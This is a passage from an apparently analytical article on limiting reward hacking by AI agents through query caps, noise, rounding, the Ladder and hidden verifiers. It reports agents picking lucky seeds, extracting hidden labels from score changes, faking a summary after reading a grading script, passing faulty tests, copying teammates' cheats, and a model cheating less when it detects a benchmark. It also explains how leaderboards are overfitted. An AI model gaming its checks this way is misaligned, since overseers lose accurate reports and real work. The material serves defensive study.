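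A cap on each task would stop this, because it would count all the agents' submissions together. It would not stop agents from trying the same popular hack once on each of a thousand tasks, which is the closer parallel to trying one common password on every account. If the hack works on 1% of verifiers, it would succeed on about ten of those tasks with a single submission to each. The developer would have to compare submissions across tasks to spot this, and the practical remedy would be to fix the weakness those verifiers share.

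A shared budget also brings back the lockout problem. If 100 agents share 1,000 submissions, one agent stuck in a loop can use them all and leave the others unable to test their work. Reserving ten submissions for each agent prevents that, but then an agent that needs eleven can't use another's unused ones.

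## Does capping attempts reduce hacking by AI agents?

In the most direct test, Anthropic researchers gave AI agents an open research problem and an automated scorer with no limit on submissions. Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026) that the agents exploited the scorer in ways nobody had predicted. Capping submissions suppressed these hacks only when the cap was extremely tight.

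### Nine agents and an unlimited scorer

The problem was *weak-to-strong supervision*, which means training a strong model with labels from a weaker one that often gets them wrong. It is a small-scale version of people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. In the main experiment, the models had to judge which of two chat replies was better. The score measured how far the strong "student" had outgrown its weak "teacher":

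score = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy).

The ceiling is the accuracy the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. The score is 0.75 if the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student is right 75% of the time, and the ceiling is 80%.

Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel, each in its own isolated workspace, and shared findings and code with each other. Wen and colleagues kept the correct labels out of these workspaces, so an agent had to send its test predictions to a remote server to get a score. The agents therefore had no local copy of the verifier, an arrangement that the comparison with stolen password files supports.

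Unlimited feedback was very useful for honest work. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two of the researchers spent a week tuning known methods and reached a score of 0.23, while the agents reached 0.97 after 800 combined hours. The agents' best method then scored 0.94 on a math dataset and 0.47 on a coding dataset, so much of the improvement was real. The method made no significant difference when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model.

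### Lucky seeds and leaked labels

Two of the hacks relied on the scorer, and one of them was to pick lucky random seeds. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples, so the same method scores slightly differently with different seeds. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many seeds, kept the highest-scoring model, used it to train the next generation, and repeated the process.

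In the other hack, an agent recovered test labels. It identified the five test items it was least sure about, then used changes in the score to find their correct labels, as in the attack on answer keys in an earlier section.

A cap on submissions does little against lucky seeds. If luck makes scores vary with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the best of 100 seeds will score about 2.5 points above the average, and the best of 10 about 1.5 points above it. Cutting submissions by 90% therefore removes only about 40% of the score inflation.

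An agent can also recover five labels with only six submissions, one to get a starting score and one more for each label. But if the test has 1,000 items and the agent had already answered about half of the five correctly, it gains only 2.5 correct answers on average, or 0.25 percentage points. With a 20-point gap between the teacher and the ceiling, that raises the score by about 0.01. Raising the score by 0.25 would take about 100 submissions.

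These numbers are illustrative, but they may explain what Wen and colleagues saw. Their example of a cap that worked is about 10 submissions over hundreds of hours of research. An agent with 10 submissions would be foolish to use six of them for a gain of 0.01. With any cap loose enough to be practical, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully but still produced the same hacks.

A cap of 10 is severe. Each training run took less than two hours, so in 200 hours the agent could do at least 100 runs one after another but get scores for only 10 of them.

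Wen and colleagues mention the cap only briefly and don't report how hacking varied with the number of submissions, so the cap of 50 might have reduced hacking somewhat or not at all. The result is decent evidence that moderate caps don't eliminate this kind of hacking, but weak evidence about how much they reduce it.

Other hacks in the same project needed few or no scores. On the math task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and had the student choose that answer. On the coding task, where the student had to predict whether programs were correct, agents simply ran the programs against their own tests. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries. When Wen and colleagues patched the tasks, the agents found new shortcuts, so the researchers recommend testing any method on entirely new datasets.

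### What happens over a longer search

In SpecBench, Zhao and colleagues measured the gap between visible and hidden test scores at every step of the search. They did not set out to test caps, but these measurements give a rough idea of what a developer would have received by stopping earlier.

The study's 30 tasks average 59 visible tests and 93 hidden ones. Three coding agents (Codex, Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode) worked on them using the three search strategies described earlier. In the middle half of the runs, the average gap never fell to zero. Codex and Claude Code began with fairly small gaps, which grew later in the search. The gap also grew under AIDE and Linear but stayed flatter under Autoresearch, the single-chain strategy that keeps its best-scoring version. In the worst tenth of runs, the gap was large throughout and often grew.

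A small gap isn't necessarily a reason to stop early, because it can also mean that nothing works yet. A program that fails every test has a gap of zero. On the C compiler task, the gaps under AIDE ranged from 0 to 99 percentage points, with a median of 55, and the zeros came from compilers that didn't work. A developer who chose a cap by the gap alone could easily stop the agent before it has built a working program.

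Changing the search strategy doesn't reliably help either. Claude Code's gap was 43 to 48 points with all three strategies. Codex got its best hidden scores with AIDE and its largest gap with Autoresearch, whereas OpenCode had its largest gap with AIDE. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model matters more than the strategy.

The gap was also widest on large tasks. It was at most 21 points on tasks whose reference solution has fewer than 10,000 lines of code, but reached 100 points above 25,000 lines. Large projects need the most debugging too, so a tight cap would do the most harm to honest work on the tasks with the widest gaps. Most of the failures were features that didn't work together, not deliberate exploits, so many would remain under any cap.

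An earlier study by the same group, included as an appendix, comes closest to measuring how hacking changes with search length. Agents tried to speed up 43 *kernels*, small programs that run on graphics chips. After each change, they could see how fast the kernel ran by itself. The researchers then put the kernel into a complete model and measured how fast it trained. They counted a result as reward hacking if the kernel ran faster by itself but training did not speed up.

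The rate of reward hacking rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. If these rates are taken at face value, stopping at step 10 would have prevented just over half of the hacks. Zhao and colleagues suggest that most genuine improvements come early and that later steps increasingly select false ones. If so, preventing those hacks would be worth losing the few genuine improvements that come later.

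The hacking rate rises more slowly than the formula for independent tries predicts. If every step had the same chance of producing a hack on every task, a rate of 26.4% after 10 steps would imply about 95% after 100. As with passwords and image classifiers, some targets take far more tries to break than others.

Part of the increase may also come from how the study counts hacks. A kernel can count as a hack only if it runs faster in isolation, and agents achieve that on more tasks as the search goes on. The definition may also include honest work, since a kernel can run faster without changing overall training time if it speeds up something that wasn't slowing training down. The result is therefore decent evidence that long searches produce more false improvements, but much weaker evidence that they lead agents to cheat.

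Repeated submissions made less difference on ImpossibleBench, a set of programming problems that agents can pass only by cheating. The cheating rate there rose from 33% to 38%.

### Searching by thinking

A model can also search before it submits anything. While it reasons about a task, it can consider many possible answers, predict how the verifier would respond to each, and submit only the most promising one. A cap on submissions doesn't limit this kind of search, and may encourage it by making each submission more valuable.

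Helff and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini, answering each logic puzzle once, gave more list-like answers instead of rules as its reasoning effort increased. Across all the models they tested, 458 of the 498 such answers were on the harder half of the difficulty levels. Similarly, in the earlier example of solvable and unsolvable tasks, most hacks came from tasks the agent couldn't solve, though the models in this study had only one attempt at each puzzle.

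The effect of reasoning is less clear across a wider range of tasks. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its user wouldn't want. In one, a sales assistant can reach its quota only by recording invalid sales. In another, a data-entry assistant has to summarize several articles, but one of the files is empty.

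All six models tested at both low and high reasoning effort exploited the settings more often at high effort. But the error bars overlapped for three of them, and every model had at least one setting where more reasoning reduced the exploits. Two Claude models were at least as likely to exploit the settings with no reasoning as with a lot of it. Reasoning can help a model notice a loophole and can also give it time to reconsider using one.

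The data-entry task shows why counting submissions can miss hacking. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the empty file, opened the grading script, and saw that the script checked only the format of the answers. It then made up a summary of an article that didn't exist. The model needed to read the script only once, so it didn't need a second attempt.

When the researchers told models to skip any task they couldn't do, the rate of made-up summaries fell below 3% for every model except Grok 4, whose rate fell to 7%. The instruction was less effective on programming problems with a faulty test. This kind of instruction targets tasks the agent can't solve, where a cap on independent tries also helps most, and it doesn't take any feedback away from honest agents.

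### When one agent's hack reaches the others

The previous section's example of 100 agents with ten tries each assumed that the agents don't communicate. If they do, one agent can share what it discovers with the whole team.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each task came from ImpossibleBench and had a visible test that accepts only a wrong answer, so a correct program always fails it. The instructions forbid agents from writing special code for the test and tell them to stop and explain if they can't complete the task. An agent cheats if it makes the faulty test pass anyway.

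When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code submissions, each marked "accepted" or "rejected". When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it also cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. Vaid showed agents identical code and changed only the label. Nearly all of them copied the cheat when it was marked "accepted", and most still copied it when it was marked "rejected". In another experiment, an AI reviewer caught 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. A rejection may give the submitting agent very little information, but its teammates can still use the rejected code as a complete example to copy.

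Cheating also spread without labels. Vaid built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the code of six neighbors, and planted one cheater in each network. When the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for agents with none.

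Vaid did not vary the number of submissions, so applying the results to query budgets is an inference. If the 100 agents work separately, with ten tries each and a 0.1% chance of a hack per try, an average of about one will find a hack. If they share a record instead, there is a 63% chance that it contains a hack after this first round. If it does, and agents copy it as often as they did in Vaid's teams, about 94 of the 100 will submit a hack in the next round. Each needs only one submission, so even a cap of one per agent wouldn't stop them.

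How much a cap could help depends on what the agents get from each other. Vaid considers whether the record may show agents *how* to cheat or may suggest that cheating is *allowed*. In these tasks, permission seems to have mattered more. Showing lone agents a working cheat, with no indication of where it came from, raised the number who cheated from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. Telling lone agents in one sentence that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests led 30 of 68 to cheat, compared with 4 of 68 who had an empty record and didn't see that sentence.

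The cheats were also easy to write, because the test file contained the wrong answer. If a hack takes hundreds of tries to find, knowing the method becomes valuable. A cap on the whole team's submissions could then delay the first discovery, and preventing it would protect everyone.

Cheating can carry over to new work. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat in their first problem's record, 70% cheated on a second problem whose record was empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a new agent took over for the second problem with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, respectively. Starting a fresh agent for each task may therefore be a good precaution, as long as the restart doesn't also reset the query budget.

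Warnings from honest agents sharply reduced cheating. With one unlabeled cheat in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated if nobody objected, 12 of 80 after one warning in the team chat, and 2 of 80 after two. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests. Removing rejected cheats from the record might also help, but nobody has tested that.

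Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. A team of agents like it might not need protection from this hack.

### Newer models cheat less often

In July 2026, cheating still seemed nearly universal. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that all five leading models that the UK's AI Security Institute tested had cheated on cybersecurity tasks. The same month, *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) described tests of 22 models at the security company Dreadnode. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the time, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, such as searching the web for a published solution.

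Results from December are very different for some of the newest models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety tests from the AI security company Gray Swan, includes a reward hacking test with 25 scenarios and results for 20 models. Gray Swan's summary covers four of the models below. The figures for the two Claude models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from a Ukrainian news report on the tracker, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

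| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Such large differences affect whether a cap is worthwhile. If a cap halved the number of hacks, then over 1,000 runs like these it would prevent about 314 hacks by Gemini 3.8 Flash but only 4 by GPT-6.2 Astra. Honest work by either model would lose the same amount of feedback. For many developers, switching models would prevent far more hacks than limiting queries.

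Besides accepted errors, the test also counts tampering with the scorer and crossing boundaries, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using, which a cap on submissions wouldn't prevent.

A low hacking rate on a test may also overstate how well a model behaves elsewhere. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating. It cheated 34% of the time, but only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark. The same line made almost no difference for its predecessor, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). If Fable 5.2 can sometimes recognize a test without being told, its score of 4.1%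 probably understates how often it cheats outside tests.

peralice calls these results very tentative, since they come from a couple of days' work. But they fit a broader pattern in which the test matters about as much as the model. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in none of Vaid's runs, in 4.1% of Gray Swan's and in about 30% of those on a benchmark that peralice is helping to develop. A developer can't take a single published rate and use it to set a query budget for a different task.

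Instructions can also reduce cheating without limiting feedback. In Kouremetis's tests, the strictest prompt, which included a list of forbidden behaviors and a warning that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, four models cheated more under instructions of this kind, and some of the remaining cheating shifted from web searches to probing the test's infrastructure.

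Better-behaved models and stricter prompts won't remove hacks that arise by accident. An agent that honestly tries 100 versions of a method and reports the best score will overstate how good the method is, just like an agent that deliberately picks lucky seeds. As deliberate cheating becomes rarer, these accidental hacks are likely to make up a larger share of the total. The inflation from picking the best score depends directly on how many scores the agent sees, but it shrinks slowly as that number falls, so a moderate cap would remove only part of it.

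## Does adding noise or giving coarser answers help?

A query cap limits the number of answers an agent gets. A developer can instead allow unlimited queries and make each answer less informative by adding random noise to the score, rounding it, or reporting it only when it clearly beats the best so far.

### Fresh noise on every answer

Suppose the verifier returns pass or fail but flips the verdict 30% of the time, with a new random draw for each query. An agent can undo this by submitting the same program repeatedly and taking the majority verdict. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of random draws strays from its expected value, limits the chance that the majority of *m* verdicts is wrong to

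e^(−2*m* × 0.2²),

where 0.2 is the gap between 70% and an even split. This falls below 5% at *m* = 38. The bound is cautious, and an exact calculation shows that about 15 repeats are enough.

An agent can search more efficiently by varying its questions instead of repeating each one, but if a random 30% of yes-or-no answers are flipped, each answer carries at most about 0.12 bits of information (1 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.7 log₂ 0.7). Finding a one-in-a-million hack by halving the possibilities takes 20 noise-free answers, so it takes at least about 170 noisy ones.

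An honest agent needs the same 15 to 38 repeats to find out whether a bug fix worked. Flipping verdicts for an agent with 380 queries is therefore much like limiting it to between 10 and 45 noise-free answers, except that the developer still pays to run all 380 queries.

The final verdict also has to be free of noise. In the earlier example, an agent solves a task on 20% of its tries, hacks it on 0.1%, and stops at the first acceptance. With 30% of verdicts flipped, 63% of the accepted outputs would be ordinary failures that passed by accident. An exact final verdict would reject those failures, but the verifier would still accept every hack.

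Noise works better when the verifier returns a score and honest improvements are large. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no items, and the developer adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. An honest improvement of 5 points shows up after about two submissions. An agent that changes one of its answers to learn the hidden one has to detect a shift of 0.1 points, which takes about 1,100 submissions. But the same noise barely slows the voting attack on leaderboards, because the scores of random submissions already have a standard deviation of 1.6 points. That attack would need only 2.6 times as many submissions as it would without noise.

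### Noise that stays the same for each submission

An agent can't average out the noise by repeating a query if the same submission always gets the same noise. A developer can arrange this by computing the noise from the program's text and a secret key. However, the agent can add a comment or rename a variable, which produces new noise without changing the program's behavior. Averaging over 38 such near-copies works as well as averaging over 38 repeats with fresh noise.

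The developer could instead compute the noise from the program's outputs on the tests, so that programs with the same behavior get the same noise. The agent would then have to change at least one output in each copy to get new noise. On a test with 1,000 items, one changed answer moves the true score by only 0.1 points, so the average over many copies would still be very close to the original program's true score. Fixed noise stops an agent from averaging it out by resubmitting the same program, but it doesn't stop an agent that can easily make small changes.

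### Noise against image attacks

In *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) added fresh random noise to every picture before classifying it. They showed that how well the defense works depends on the size of the noise relative to the small changes that an attack such as NES makes to the picture. Larger noise hides these changes better and also hinders an attacker who averages over repeated queries. But it causes more mistakes on ordinary pictures, so the researchers trained the classifier further on noisy pictures to help it tolerate the noise.

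An attacker who averages answers to cancel out the noise needs four times as many queries each time the noise doubles. This may still be affordable if the attack needs few queries without noise. The Square Attack took a mean of 73 queries on one classifier, so a hundredfold increase would cost about $18 per picture at the 2018 price of $2.40 per thousand queries.

*Random Logit Scaling*, a more recent defense, rescales the scores at random without changing which label ranks highest. This doesn't affect users or attackers who need only the top label, so the defense can at best push other attackers toward the slower label-only methods.

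### Rounding

When Blum and Hardt studied Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning competitions, it rounded its leaderboard scores to five decimal places, which is far too fine to help. They prove that the voting attack still works when every reported score is off by as much as 1/√*n*, or 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 items, so rounding to the nearest whole point would not stop it either.

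Even very coarse rounding can reveal whether individual answers are right. If scores are rounded to the nearest ten percentage points, a submission with 749 right answers out of 1,000 shows 70%, and one with 750 shows 80%. An agent that finds such a boundary can stay next to it, change one answer at a time, and learn from each jump in the score whether the change was right. The Boundary Attack on image classifiers exploits the boundary between two labels in much the same way.

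### The Ladder, step by step

Blum and Hardt's Ladder also restricts when a score comes out at all. The developer chooses a step size η, such as one percentage point, and handles each submission as follows:

1. Compute its score on the hidden answers.
2. If the score beats the best reported score by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and report it as the new best.
3. Otherwise, report the old best again.

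An agent whose best score is 60% sees "60%" again whether its next submission scores 60.8% or 20%. This hides the information the voting attack needs to tell slightly lucky submissions from slightly unlucky ones.

The reported score can rise by the step size η only about 1/η times, so most answers repeat the previous score. Knowing which submissions set records, and what the records were, is enough to reconstruct every answer. By Blum and Hardt's count, 1,000 submissions with a step of 10 percentage points reveal at most about 180 bits. This cap limits how far the agent can overfit, by the counting argument given earlier.

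With a well-chosen step, the error in the reported best score after *k* submissions on *n* items is at most on the order of (log *k*/*n*)^(1/3). On an ordinary leaderboard, the error can be on the order of √(*k*/*n*). The table compares the two for 10,000 items, ignoring constant factors, so only the pattern is meaningful.

| Submissions | Ordinary leaderboard | Ladder | Lower limit for any method, √(log *k*/*n*) |
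|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

At 1,000 submissions, the Ladder's worst-case error is less than a third of the ordinary leaderboard's. With ten times as many submissions, the ordinary leaderboard's error triples, while the Ladder's rises by only a tenth. But the Ladder's error of nine percentage points is still large, and it shrinks slowly as the test grows. Zheng (2015) estimates in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* that a precision of 10 points requires about 1,000 test items, and 1 point about a million.

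Blum and Hardt also rescored 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle competition with the Ladder. Only a few places in the top ten changed, and none of the differences were statistically significant. This shows that the Ladder ranks finished work about as well as exact scores do. But the competitors had seen ordinary scores throughout, so the result doesn't show that they could have done equally good work with less feedback.

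### Near-copies and extra accounts

Choosing the step size is awkward, so Blum and Hardt offer a version that doesn't need one. It compares each submission with the previous best item by item and reports any gain larger than one standard error of the difference. Zheng found that an attacker can game this version by swapping a "yes" and a "no" in each submission. When two submissions differ in only two answers, the standard error is only about 1.4 items. Correcting both answers gains two items, which is enough to be reported. Coding agents mostly submit near-copies of earlier work, so the fixed step is safer for them.

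The Ladder is also weak against multiple accounts if it keeps a separate best score for each account. Zheng proves an error bound of order (*M* log *k*/*n*)^(1/3) for an attacker with *M* accounts. With 1,000 submissions and 10,000 items, ten accounts roughly double the bound, from 0.09 to 0.19. An attacker who opens a new account for every submission sees every score and learns at least as much as from an ordinary leaderboard.

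A developer running many agents should keep one best score per task and share it among all of them. Exact rankings are risky too. Zheng describes an attacker with two accounts who sees only ranks, not scores. The accounts take turns submitting the current best answers with one changed, and a rise in rank shows that the change was right. Repeating this eventually gives the attacker a perfect score.

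### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues, whose simulated analyst scored 63% on data with nothing to find, proposed a remedy in the same 2015 paper. The analyst can see one dataset in full, the training set, and can question a second one, the holdout, only through a filter. For each question, the filter:

1. computes the answer on both datasets;
2. returns the training answer if the two agree to within a slightly randomized threshold;
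3. otherwise returns the holdout answer with some noise, and subtracts one from a budget.

When results on the training set and the holdout agree, the analyst learns almost nothing new about the holdout, so the budget counts only the questions on which the analyst has overfitted the training set. The required holdout size grows with the logarithm of the total number of questions, but roughly with the square root of the number that count against the budget. In the simulation, the filter prevented the analyst from overfitting to the holdout.

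For a coding agent, the visible tests could serve as the training set and a hidden suite as the holdout. An agent whose program works equally well on both could query as often as it liked, so this method would restrict honest work less than a plain cap. But the method assumes that both sets are samples from the same population. SpecBench's hidden tests combine features that the visible tests check separately, so an honest but incomplete program would do worse on the hidden tests and use up the budget.

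### Returning only decisions

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes REUSE, a method for testing changes to an AI system that improves over many rounds. In each round, a model proposes several changes, and REUSE compares each one with the current version on a fixed hidden set of tasks. REUSE reports only which change it accepted, if any, and returns no scores. The model can get unlimited feedback from separate development data.

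To compare two versions, REUSE uses the tasks that one version passes and the other fails. Without a real improvement, the new version would win at most half of these on average, so a long run of wins is evidence of a real improvement.

How long a run REUSE demands depends on how much the model could have learned so far. If REUSE has accepted *p* changes in *t* − 1 rounds, choosing among *K* candidates each time, the number of possible histories is

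C(*t* − 1, *p*) × *K*^*p*,

where C(*t* − 1, *p*) counts the ways to choose which rounds had an accepted change. REUSE divides the allowed chance of error among all these histories. Suppose that chance is 5% for the whole run, *K* is 8, and half of each share goes to this test (the rest goes to estimating the size of the improvement). In round 1, eleven wins without a loss are enough. In round 50, after three accepted changes, it takes 48.

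With a probability of at least 95%, every change accepted during the run is an improvement on the population of tasks. This guarantee holds for any model proposing the changes, however capable, provided that the hidden tasks are an independent random sample and that nothing about them leaks except through the decisions.

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on one task, predicting the type of forest cover. In each of 200 rounds, a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, proposed up to eight changes to a prediction program. The table covers 30 runs with 2,000 hidden examples. An accepted change counts as false if it did not improve performance on 50,000 further examples.

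| Rule for accepting a change | Accepted per run | False ones in all 30 runs | Real improvement, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score on the hidden set | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 |
| A separate 5% test for each change | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 |
| 5% split evenly over all comparisons | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 |

REUSE clearly prevented false improvements. But always taking the highest score led to an equally good program, so most of the 75 mistakes can't have done much harm. That approach overstated the final improvement by 0.43 points, compared with 0.05 for REUSE. Here, the main benefit of REUSE was an accurate record of which changes had worked.

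REUSE's advantage over the even split is also hard to explain. Under the published formulas, with the same 5% error budget, REUSE becomes stricter than the even split within about ten rounds, yet it accepted more changes. The difference may come from how each method used the development data rather than from the error budget.

A strict test can also reject real improvements. If two versions give different results on 10% of tasks, the smallest improvement that REUSE can reliably detect with 2,000 examples is about 2.7 points in round 1 and 5.7 points in round 50 of the example above. An agent that improves by half a point at a time would get only rejections unless it used the development data to combine many small steps into a large one.

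### Clear improvements on several criteria

As an earlier section explained, reporting separate scores for several tasks makes a test much easier to overfit. Hiding the scores doesn't remove the problem. Allouah and Duchi prove that with many criteria, a verifier that reports only the approximate winner under each weighting of them still needs a test whose size grows with the square root of the number of submissions.

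The Frontier Ladder keeps a new set of scores only if it clearly beats the earlier ones under some allowed weighting of the criteria. It adds noise to that comparison and to the scores it keeps. For a fixed number of criteria, the required test set size then grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of submissions, as it does for a single score. But the required size can grow exponentially with the number of criteria, so with enough criteria the square-root rule needs a smaller test set.

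They also tested a simpler restriction on HELM Capabilities, a set of five tasks for language models. They reported a submission only if it beat every earlier one by more than 0.5 points, either on the fixed overall average or, when they gave separate scores, under at least one weighting of those scores. This reduced the share of trials in which their attack produced a false winner from 56% to 8% with a single overall score, but only from 93% to 67% with separate scores. A larger margin reduced false winners further, but it can also hide real improvements. A developer who wants to allow many submissions would do better to report one overall score.

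### How much do people overfit in practice?

All these guarantees cover the worst case, and ordinary competitions are far from it. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 Kaggle competitions. Competitors could repeatedly check their score on a public part of the test data, while a private part, used only once, decided the final ranking. Overfitting would have raised public scores while private scores stalled, but in nearly all the competitions the two rose together.

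One speech recognition competition received 24,263 submissions and had 3,171 public test items. This puts √(*k*/*n*) well above 1, so the worst-case formula allows any amount of overfitting. Yet among the top tenth of submissions, public and private scores differed by only about one percentage point, and the private scores tended to be higher.

The exceptions mostly had very small test sets or public test data that differed from the private test data. One competition's public test set had 90 items, and another competition took all its data from seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for protection. They also question whether limiting test reuse makes results more reliable.

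That last point needs some caution because Kaggle already limits how often competitors can submit. The study shows that limited feedback spread over many teams causes little overfitting, but not how much a single team with unlimited feedback would overfit.

Later reviews broadly agree. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) adds that image classifiers kept almost the same ranking when researchers tested them on newly collected pictures. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) studied automated searches for good training settings, which are closer to what an agent does. It found no harm from reusing the validation data in about 60% of the searches and at least some harm in the rest.

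Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers avoid overfitting because they mostly respond to clear improvements, and so unintentionally follow the Ladder. An agent that reacts to every small change in its score would not have this protection.

### Does the good record carry over to agents?

In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) gave research agents based on Claude Opus eight machine learning problems and a validation score after each attempt. Over runs of up to several hundred attempts, scores on the validation data stayed close to scores on unseen data. In 38 of 41 cases, a new agent with no access to the validation data roughly matched the original result when given a summary of the original agent's method in at most 32 tokens (word fragments). A summary that short has little room for accidental details of that data.

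They then replaced the scores with a single bit indicating whether the new model beat the best so far. On all eight problems, the agents did as well as before or slightly better. This is good evidence that coarse feedback can do very little harm to honest work. But the agents still had training data to learn from, and they were mostly choosing between approaches with large differences. A coding agent needs more than one bit of feedback to find the cause of a failed test.

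The same agents overfitted badly when Bertran and colleagues gave them the validation data itself and told them to maximize the score by any means. In several cases, the datasets were also smaller or deliberately mislabeled. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unseen data. Some agents had trained on the validation examples. A new agent given a short summary, but not the validation data, couldn't reproduce the inflated results. This test flagged all 38 of these checkpoints and only 6 of the other 64.

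Small tests are a problem even without such pressure. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent looked for a way to predict a model's score on 107 computer-use tasks from its results on 32 of them. The agent's only feedback was its average prediction error on six models. Over 34 attempts, that error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, while the error on a seventh, unseen model rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

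*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) reports a similar failure for harnesses, the software that surrounds a model and turns it into an agent. An AI system improved a harness on 45 tasks and chose the version that did best on 10 more. That version showed no significant improvement on 34 new tasks. According to *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), several earlier studies also found that such gains shrink or vanish on new tasks.

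The good record therefore seems to carry over when the test has thousands of items and the agent sees only scores. But many agent benchmarks have only a few dozen tasks. At a true success rate of 63%, the score on 10 tasks has a standard error of 15 percentage points, so the highest-scoring of several versions will often have come first by luck.

Accidental noise in an agent's scores does harm, unlike noise a developer adds to feedback on purpose. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) studied why research agents seemed to overfit during long runs. Earlier agents had scored their own work on changing random splits of the data, so a poor solution could win through a lucky split or a bug. The new system scored every candidate on the same hidden labels and used a separate set for the final choice. Its average percentile rank in Kaggle competitions rose from 81.5 after 24 hours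 to 83.1 after 72. The paper concludes that noisy evaluation, not memorized data, had caused the earlier decline. If a developer adds noise to an agent's feedback, the software that picks the final winner should still use exact scores.

### When the criterion is wrong

All these methods depend on the agent learning about the hidden data only through the verifier's answers. Codex got the correct outputs for its lookup table from GCC instead. The Ladder would have reported the table's 97% as a new record.

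The methods protect only against overfitting a finite sample. They keep the score on the sample close to the score on the whole population of tests, but that doesn't help if the score doesn't measure what the user wants. For example, the suite used to develop Claude's C compiler contained only valid programs. Adding more valid programs would not have revealed that the compiler accepts invalid ones, and REUSE could correctly certify that each change improved the score on valid programs without detecting this flaw.

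Noise doesn't help with this either. If a reward model overrates long answers, then it still overrates them on average after the developer adds random error, and an agent with enough queries will find that out. (Noisy rewards during training raise further issues, which a later section covers.)

Testing on new tasks can miss the same kind of fault. *Bad Genius* (2026) distinguishes shortcuts that work on one task from shortcuts that work across a whole benchmark because they exploit a feature of the setup that every task shares. The second kind still works on held-out tasks. *Bad Genius* proposes changing the setup as well as the tasks and checking how much of the improvement remains.

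Another approach is to check the verifier against something more trustworthy. In *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, Lonkar (2026) proposes testing every candidate change to an agent on new examples, and using a separate sample to measure how far the automatic evaluator departs from a reference procedure, such as a panel of human judges. Lonkar has tried this only in a statistical simulation. The guarantee is relative to the reference procedure, so the method would miss any mistake that the judges share with the evaluator.

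## Does hiding the verifier help?

Noise and rounding limit what an agent learns from a verifier's answers, but agents can also learn about a verifier by reading its files or guessing how it works. A developer can try to close off those routes by hiding:

- the verifier's code, so that the agent doesn't know how an output becomes a score;
- its test cases, so that the agent knows what kind of thing the verifier checks but not which examples it uses;
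- its answers, so that the agent gets no verdict or score while it works;
- its existence, so that the agent doesn't know that a check takes place.

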